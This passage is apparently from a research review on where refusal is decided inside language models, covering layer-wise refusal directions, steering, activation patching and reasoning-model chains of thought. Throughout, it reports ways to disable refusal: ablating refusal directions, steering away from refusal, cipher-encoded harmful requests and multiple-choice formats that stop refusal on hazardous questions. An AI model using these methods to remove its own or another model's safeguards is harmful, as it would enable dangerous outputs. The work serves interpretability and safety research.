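| A probe predicts admissions of ignorance best | Qwen3 1.7B | 28 of 28 | 1.00 | *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* |

The studies broadly agree that information about the request is readable first, interventions on refusal become effective around the middle layers, and effects on wording are clearest near the end. The stages overlap, though. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B already affects wording, and the probability of a refusal opening in Llama-3.1 8B rises gradually from about layer 11.

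Results for Llama-3.1 8B alone range from layer 6 to layer 30, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A probe identifies the task in early layers because the task is visible in the instruction itself. Whether the model will refuse a borderline request depends on more of the text, and a probe for refusal can keep improving into later layers. The choice of prompts also affects the result, as the XSTest comparison in Qwen2.5-Omni showed.

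Even with the same questions and type of probe, the best layer for predicting admissions of ignorance differed between models. It was the last layer in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, but layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

### One growing signal or several

The same sequence of stages could come from one refusal signal that grows with depth or from several signals that replace one another. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) argue for separate signals in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the point in the reply where the model gives its verdict. The two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. The harm direction best separated refused from answered requests at layer 9, while the difference between those requests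 along the refusal direction kept growing until layer 18.

They also added the harm direction at every step of generation, on harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered. The share it now refused depended on the layer:

| Layer | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The decline might partly reflect the fixed strength of the intervention, since activations generally grow with depth and the same vector then makes less difference. When the researchers added the vector at layer 10 in a single pass, the logit lens showed refusal words becoming more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the output. The vector caused refusals only when they added it again for each new token. In this model, a direction can pass the causal test at a layer well before the layers where refusal words dominate.

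The evidence for a separate late signal is less complete. Adding the refusal direction itself produced at most one refusal in five attempts. The two directions also come from different tokens and labels, so their low cosine similarity does not show that one signal changes direction with depth.

A better comparison would keep the prompts, labels and token position fixed and compute the cosine between directions from different layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such comparisons are meaningful because all layers write to the same residual stream. But a low cosine has more than one explanation. Suppose the difference in means is (3, 0) at layer 10:

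| What happens by layer 20 | Difference at layer 20 | Cosine with layer 10 | Projection onto the layer-10 direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal grows | (9, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| A second signal joins it | (3, 9) | 0.32 | 3 |
| A second signal replaces it | (0, 9) | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, the cosine falls to 0.32 although the first signal hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need to report the projection as well as the cosine. True replacement also requires some component to cancel the first signal.

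Studies of other concepts suggest that directions often change a great deal across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of the region where it takes shape. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most directions were nearly perpendicular across distant layers, but one kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. For refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating difference-in-means vectors from several layers worked no better than ablating one, which is some indirect evidence of continuity.

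It is also hard to tell which cosines are too high to be chance, because activations at template tokens vary along far fewer dimensions than the 4,096 in the full space. Two random directions in the full space typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, but Reblitz-Richardson's chance range for Llama-3.1 8B extended to 0.51. By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 would be weak evidence of a common signal.

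Interventions could distinguish a new refusal signal from a stronger version of the earlier one better than cosine similarities can. Researchers could take one direction from layer 10 and another from layer 20, remove any overlap between them, and ablate each at both layers. If a second signal has replaced the first, ablating the layer-10 direction should stop refusal at layer 10 but not at layer 20, and ablating the layer-20 direction should do the opposite. If one signal has simply grown, removing the overlap will leave almost nothing of the second direction. The experiments in Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 2 9B instead used a different direction or set of features at each layer, so a change in effect could come from the depth, from what the researchers removed, or both.

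## Whether the layer profile shows when refusal is decided

Findings about layers easily turn into claims about timing, such as that a model decides to refuse at layer 12. The argument behind such a claim has three premises:

1. The most effective refusal direction comes from layer l.
2. The most effective direction comes from the layer where the model represents refusal.
3. What the model represents at that layer fixes whether it refuses.

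If all three hold, the model decides at layer l.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the method. Several groups selected layers 10 to 12 in Llama-3.1 8B, but in Llama-3.1 70B the selected layer moved from 25 to 41 when researchers changed the type of intervention.

The second premise is the weakest because the 2024 ranking depends on the vector, not the layer it came from. So the highest-ranked vector may come from a layer well after those that produced the refusal direction.

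The third premise fails if a model can represent something clearly without that representation determining its reply. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes such a case, using questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In four models, a probe at the best layer recognised sensitive questions with 94% to 99% accuracy. Yet in a hand-checked sample of replies, Qwen2.5 7B gave propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time and refused 12% of the time. The case is only an analogy, because the probes detected a topic rather than refusal. But the usual refusal direction also comes from comparing kinds of request, and it may partly represent harmfulness.

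### What "decided" could mean

The prompt and the parameters determine a model's first-token probabilities before the first layer runs, so in one sense every refusal would count as decided at layer 0.

A more useful definition is that a refusal is decided at a given point if nothing the model computes afterward changes the outcome, as long as no researcher inserts a vector or text.

Researchers could test this with a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. From layer l onward, they would replace the activations on the harmful request's tokens with those from the harmless request, without replacing those on the template tokens. If the model still refuses, the template tokens already held enough information by layer l to determine the outcome. If it answers, the later layers still depended on the harmful request's tokens.

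The result may fall between these two cases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen and colleagues) scores a patch by how far it moves the gap between the leading refusal and compliance tokens. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the patch fully reproduces the other prompt's behaviour. For example, if the gap is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and −1 after patching, the patch has moved the gap 7 of the 10 units and scores 0.7. The model now favours the compliance token, but only the full reply shows whether it has stopped refusing.

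Whether refusal is already decided at a given layer also depends on what counts as a different outcome. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removing the features for refusals about the model itself at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B cut outright refusals of questions about the model from 65% to 40%. Deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and only the remaining 10% of replies were neither. In many cases, then, the model was going to withhold an answer either way, but the form of its reply was still undecided at layer 20.

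Reblitz-Richardson comes closest to the twin test. In Llama-3.1 8B, this experiment removed harmful content at one layer by patching in activations from a harmless twin, then measured the change in the projection onto the refusal direction:

| Layer of the patch | Change in the refusal projection | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | −0.20 | Yes |
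| 16 | −0.014 | No |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16. But removing harmful content halfway through OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B still lowered the projection.

This is suggestive, but it comes from an internal measurement, which the model's replies might not follow. The sizes are also unstable, since a fuller test at layer 12 gave −0.57. More importantly, adding harmful content at layer 16 of Llama still raised the projection by 0.142. If both refusals and answers were settled by then, adding harmful content should have had no effect either. The results are consistent with refusals, but not answers, being settled by layer 16, so that a late sign of harm can still cause a refusal.

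*From Detection to Refusal* found a similar asymmetry when it swapped only the output of attention heads that detect harm. In five of six models, copying the harmless output into a harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in what later refusal heads contributed. Copying the harmful output into a harmless run closed 39% to 71% of it.

### An interval instead of a layer

Most experiments add or remove a direction instead of swapping activations between twin prompts, and they give two rough bounds on where refusal is decided. The lower bound is the causal threshold, the first layer where adding that layer's own direction causes refusal. The upper bound is the last layer where removing the direction still prevents refusal, since refusal no longer depends on the direction after that layer.

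In Qwen 1.8B, adding the layer-15 direction caused refusal, and removing it stopped having an effect after about layer 17 of 24. The interval therefore runs from layer 15 or earlier to about layer 17. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the direction caused refusal at layer 16 of 28. Removing it still had a large effect at layer 20, the last layer Foo and Lee tested, so the upper bound is unknown.

Even a narrow interval would show only where the outcome depends on the direction. Suppose layer 8 of a model represents a request as harmful, and this always causes layer 12 to write the refusal direction. Removing the direction at layer 14 prevents the refusal, but the model's ordinary computation would not have removed it. By the definition above, the outcome was settled at layer 8, before the interval begins.

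The bounds also depend on the size of the intervention. In the invented model above, layers 3 and 4 write 2 and 3 along the refusal direction on a harmful prompt and nothing on a harmless one. Layer 5 triggers a refusal if the total is at least 4.

| Where researchers add the layer's own direction | Added once | Added at double strength |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | 0, answer | 0, answer |
| After layer 3 | 2, answer | 4, refusal |
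| After layer 4 | 5, refusal | 10, refusal |

Doubling the vector moves the lower bound from layer 4 to layer 3 in the same model. Researchers cannot find the earliest possible layer by using a very large vector, because the output eventually breaks down. In *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, the July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1 8B, adding the layer-12 vector at its natural length made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests in coherent text. With the vector rescaled to a length of 20, the model repeated "prohibited" until it ran out of tokens.

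Two experiments can also unintentionally change activations by different amounts. The 2024 paper adds the same vector to every prompt's activations, while the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* sets the projection onto the refusal direction to the average for harmful prompts. If the average projection is 1 for harmless prompts and 5 for harmful ones, the first method adds the difference of 4, so a harmless prompt that starts at 3 ends at 7. With the second method, it ends at 5.

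The result of the addition test also depends on where the vector is added. Arditi and colleagues added theirs at each token of the reply as the model wrote it, and in Sarvam-30B only this kind of repeated addition caused refusals. A layer can therefore pass the test with repeated addition but fail it when the vector is added only once, at the end of the prompt.

The logit lens does not narrow the interval. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used it to trace the words of 17 refusals through the layers of a chat model. In the ten refusals the paper shows in detail, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. In nine of those ten, the word that opened the refusal clause, such as "cannot", first became the top prediction between layers 19 and 27. The paper notes that this does not identify a causal decision point.

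### Refusals settled in the written reasoning

A reasoning model makes another pass through its layers for every token of its chain of thought before the reply begins. Yamaguchi and colleagues investigated where refusals form in this longer process. Three of their four models learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning that included reasoning about safety policies.

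They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five replies for each chain, then scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone settled the outcome, fixing the chain of thought should not make the scores more consistent. It did in all four models:

| Model | Average spread for one prompt | Average spread with the reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
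| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the standard deviation, and part of the drop is an artefact of small groups. If one reply in 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within five groups of five is 0.08. This could explain much of the drop in the distilled models, though not the fall of over 90% in GPT-OSS.

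Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, five chains of thought from the distilled Llama model had scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, each averaged over ten replies. That pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the outcome was settled between the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning.

To find out where in the reasoning this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model regenerate the rest ten times from each cut. The spread collapsed within the first few sentences in the distilled Llama model, often after the first, but shrank gradually in GPT-OSS.

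The opening sentence of the reasoning did not always determine the outcome. When the distilled Llama model began its reasoning about a hoax website by noting that the user was asking for one, the average score was 0.00. When it began "Okay, so I need to create", the average was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the outcome still varied between attempts. Because the researchers chose prompts whose outcome depended on the reasoning, these results do not show how common such cases are.

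They also looked for refusal directions in the activations, and computed two for each model. The prompt-level direction compares prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, using the template tokens after the request. The reasoning-level direction compares chains of thought that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance, averaging over all the reasoning tokens. For each kind, they swept the layers, ablated each layer's direction throughout the model, and kept the one that raised compliance most while the output stayed coherent. The scores below come from 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse:

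| Model | Prompt-level source layer | Reasoning-level source layer | Score after prompt-level ablation | Score after reasoning-level ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

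The reasoning-level direction came from a layer four to eight layers later in every model, so the first premise does not identify a single layer even within one model. On a broader set of 487 prompts, ablating either direction reduced refusals in all four models. In GPT-OSS, refusals fell from 93% to 7% after ablating the prompt-level direction and to 3.5% after ablating the reasoning-level one. The prompt-level scores for GPT-OSS are hard to interpret because 40% of its attempts on the 24 prompts never finished and were counted as 0.

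Neither direction shows when the model decides to refuse. Ablation acted on every token, so removing the prompt-level direction also changed the model's written reasoning. The reasoning-level direction averages over the whole chain of reasoning, including any sentences after the one in which the model concludes that it must refuse. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, but they were computed from different tokens and different comparisons.

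*Beyond a Single Direction* separates the effect of the activations from the effect of the text. It used the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that the model refuses, and steered the activations away from refusal:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% to 43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
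| None | Rewritten during steering | 48% |

The rewritten text alone had about half the effect of the text and steering combined. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because a model trained to reason first is in an unfamiliar situation without its reasoning.

A refusal signal can also be strong for most of the reasoning and then disappear. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a probe's refusal score along the chain of thought. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the score dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. By the definition above, the high score midway through the reasoning did not mark a settled refusal.

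GPT-OSS shows why that definition needs the word "ordinary". When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an analysis that argued for refusing, the model refused seven out of seven harmless requests. Inserting an analysis that argued for helping reversed six of ten refusals, or five in a repeat. But the model might never have written those analyses itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that on most prompts, GPT-OSS's outcome hardly varied between chains of thought. Many of its refusals may therefore be settled by the end of the prompt, even though a researcher can still overturn them.

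### When the answer has to be a single letter

Refusal can also disappear because of the requested answer format. Epifantsev and colleagues took their questions about hazardous knowledge from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. They removed the answer options to make the questions open-ended, then had Llama-3.1 8B answer each one ten times. When the model was given the options and told to reply with only a letter, it refused almost none of the questions, including those it had refused in most of the ten open-ended attempts. It answered those previously refused questions about as accurately as the rest.

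Epifantsev and colleagues compared the two formats using a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction at each layer. On open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal opening rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25. In letter format, that probability stayed near zero, and the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at layer 11. It was about 0.34 for openly harmful prompts and 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model mostly refused. For the same questions in letter format, it was about 0.035, almost as low as the score of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction made practically no difference to which letter the model chose.

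The internal difference appears at about the depth where selection methods find the refusal direction, which fits the idea that something in the middle layers governs refusal. But the evidence is weaker than the threefold gap makes it look, because cosine similarity falls when other parts of an activation grow, and the model has more to represent when a prompt includes four options and a format instruction. The projection onto the refusal direction would have been a better measure. In Qwen3 8B, the cosines were close to zero in both formats.

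Epifantsev and colleagues then tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. In Llama, they disabled the ten attention heads, mostly in layers 24 to 31, that contributed most to the letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3 8B, however, refusal did not return.

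They take this as causal evidence that the two processes compete, but heads at layer 24 or later cannot have weakened the refusal direction at layer 11. Those heads can only affect the competition between tokens near the output. Token probabilities also sum to 1, so making the letters less likely makes other tokens more likely even if the refusal signal has not changed. Whatever suppresses the direction at layer 11 must come earlier, and the format instruction is the obvious candidate. A direct test would be to add the direction back at layer 11 in letter format and check whether the model refuses.

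### A middle band or a decision spread over layers and tokens

The claim that refusal is decided in the middle layers is strongest when it refers to a band of layers rather than a single layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, selection methods choose layers 10 to 12, the opening words of a refusal begin to gain probability at layer 11, the letter format weakens the direction there, and removing harmful content has no clear effect by layer 16. These measurements have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for the band.

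In Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, Frank found an attention head in an intermediate layer that acts as a gate. Disabling it weakened most of the later heads tested that push towards refusal (five of six in Qwen). When harmful requests to Phi were written in a cipher, the activations at the gate's layer resembled those for harmless requests, and a signal of harm appeared only around layers 24 to 29. Phi refused none of the 120 requests. When Frank replaced the gate's activation with the one from the plain-text version, an automated check counted 58 refusals. The signal evidently came too late to trigger refusal, or did not reflect real recognition of harm. In Qwen, the same replacement produced no refusals, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain-text prompts.

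If refusal is decided in the band, swapping a harmful request for its harmless counterpart should change the reply when the swap is made at layers up to the band, but not after it. The band should also lie at about the same depth for most harmful requests.

Frank's results also give some support to the view that the decision is spread across layers. Human raters compared 33 of Phi's replies per condition. Phi refused all 33 without intervention, 32 with the gate head disabled, and 30 with a group of heads disabled at either layer 13 or layer 16. When Frank intervened on ten heads from different layers, Phi refused only 8. Like disabling the gate head, patching single heads in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* had little effect.

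But these experiments show that many components write the refusal signal, and a narrow band of later layers could still read the total. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues could stop most refusals in four models by ablating the whole residual stream at one well-chosen layer. Reasoning models are stronger evidence that the decision is spread out, because the text they generate can change the outcome long after the prompt. Qwen3.5-VL-27B is also stronger evidence, because a change at layer 52 of 64 could still reverse a refusal that depended on a small difference in wording.

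If the decision to refuse is spread across layers, the depth at which it is settled should vary from prompt to prompt, with borderline requests settling later than openly harmful ones. Researchers could test this by grouping requests by how often the model refuses them, then finding the last layer at which swapping in activations from the matched harmless prompt changes the full reply. If the decision is instead made in one band of layers, this last layer should be at a similar depth for every group. In reasoning models, researchers would have to repeat the swap after each sentence of the chain of thought.
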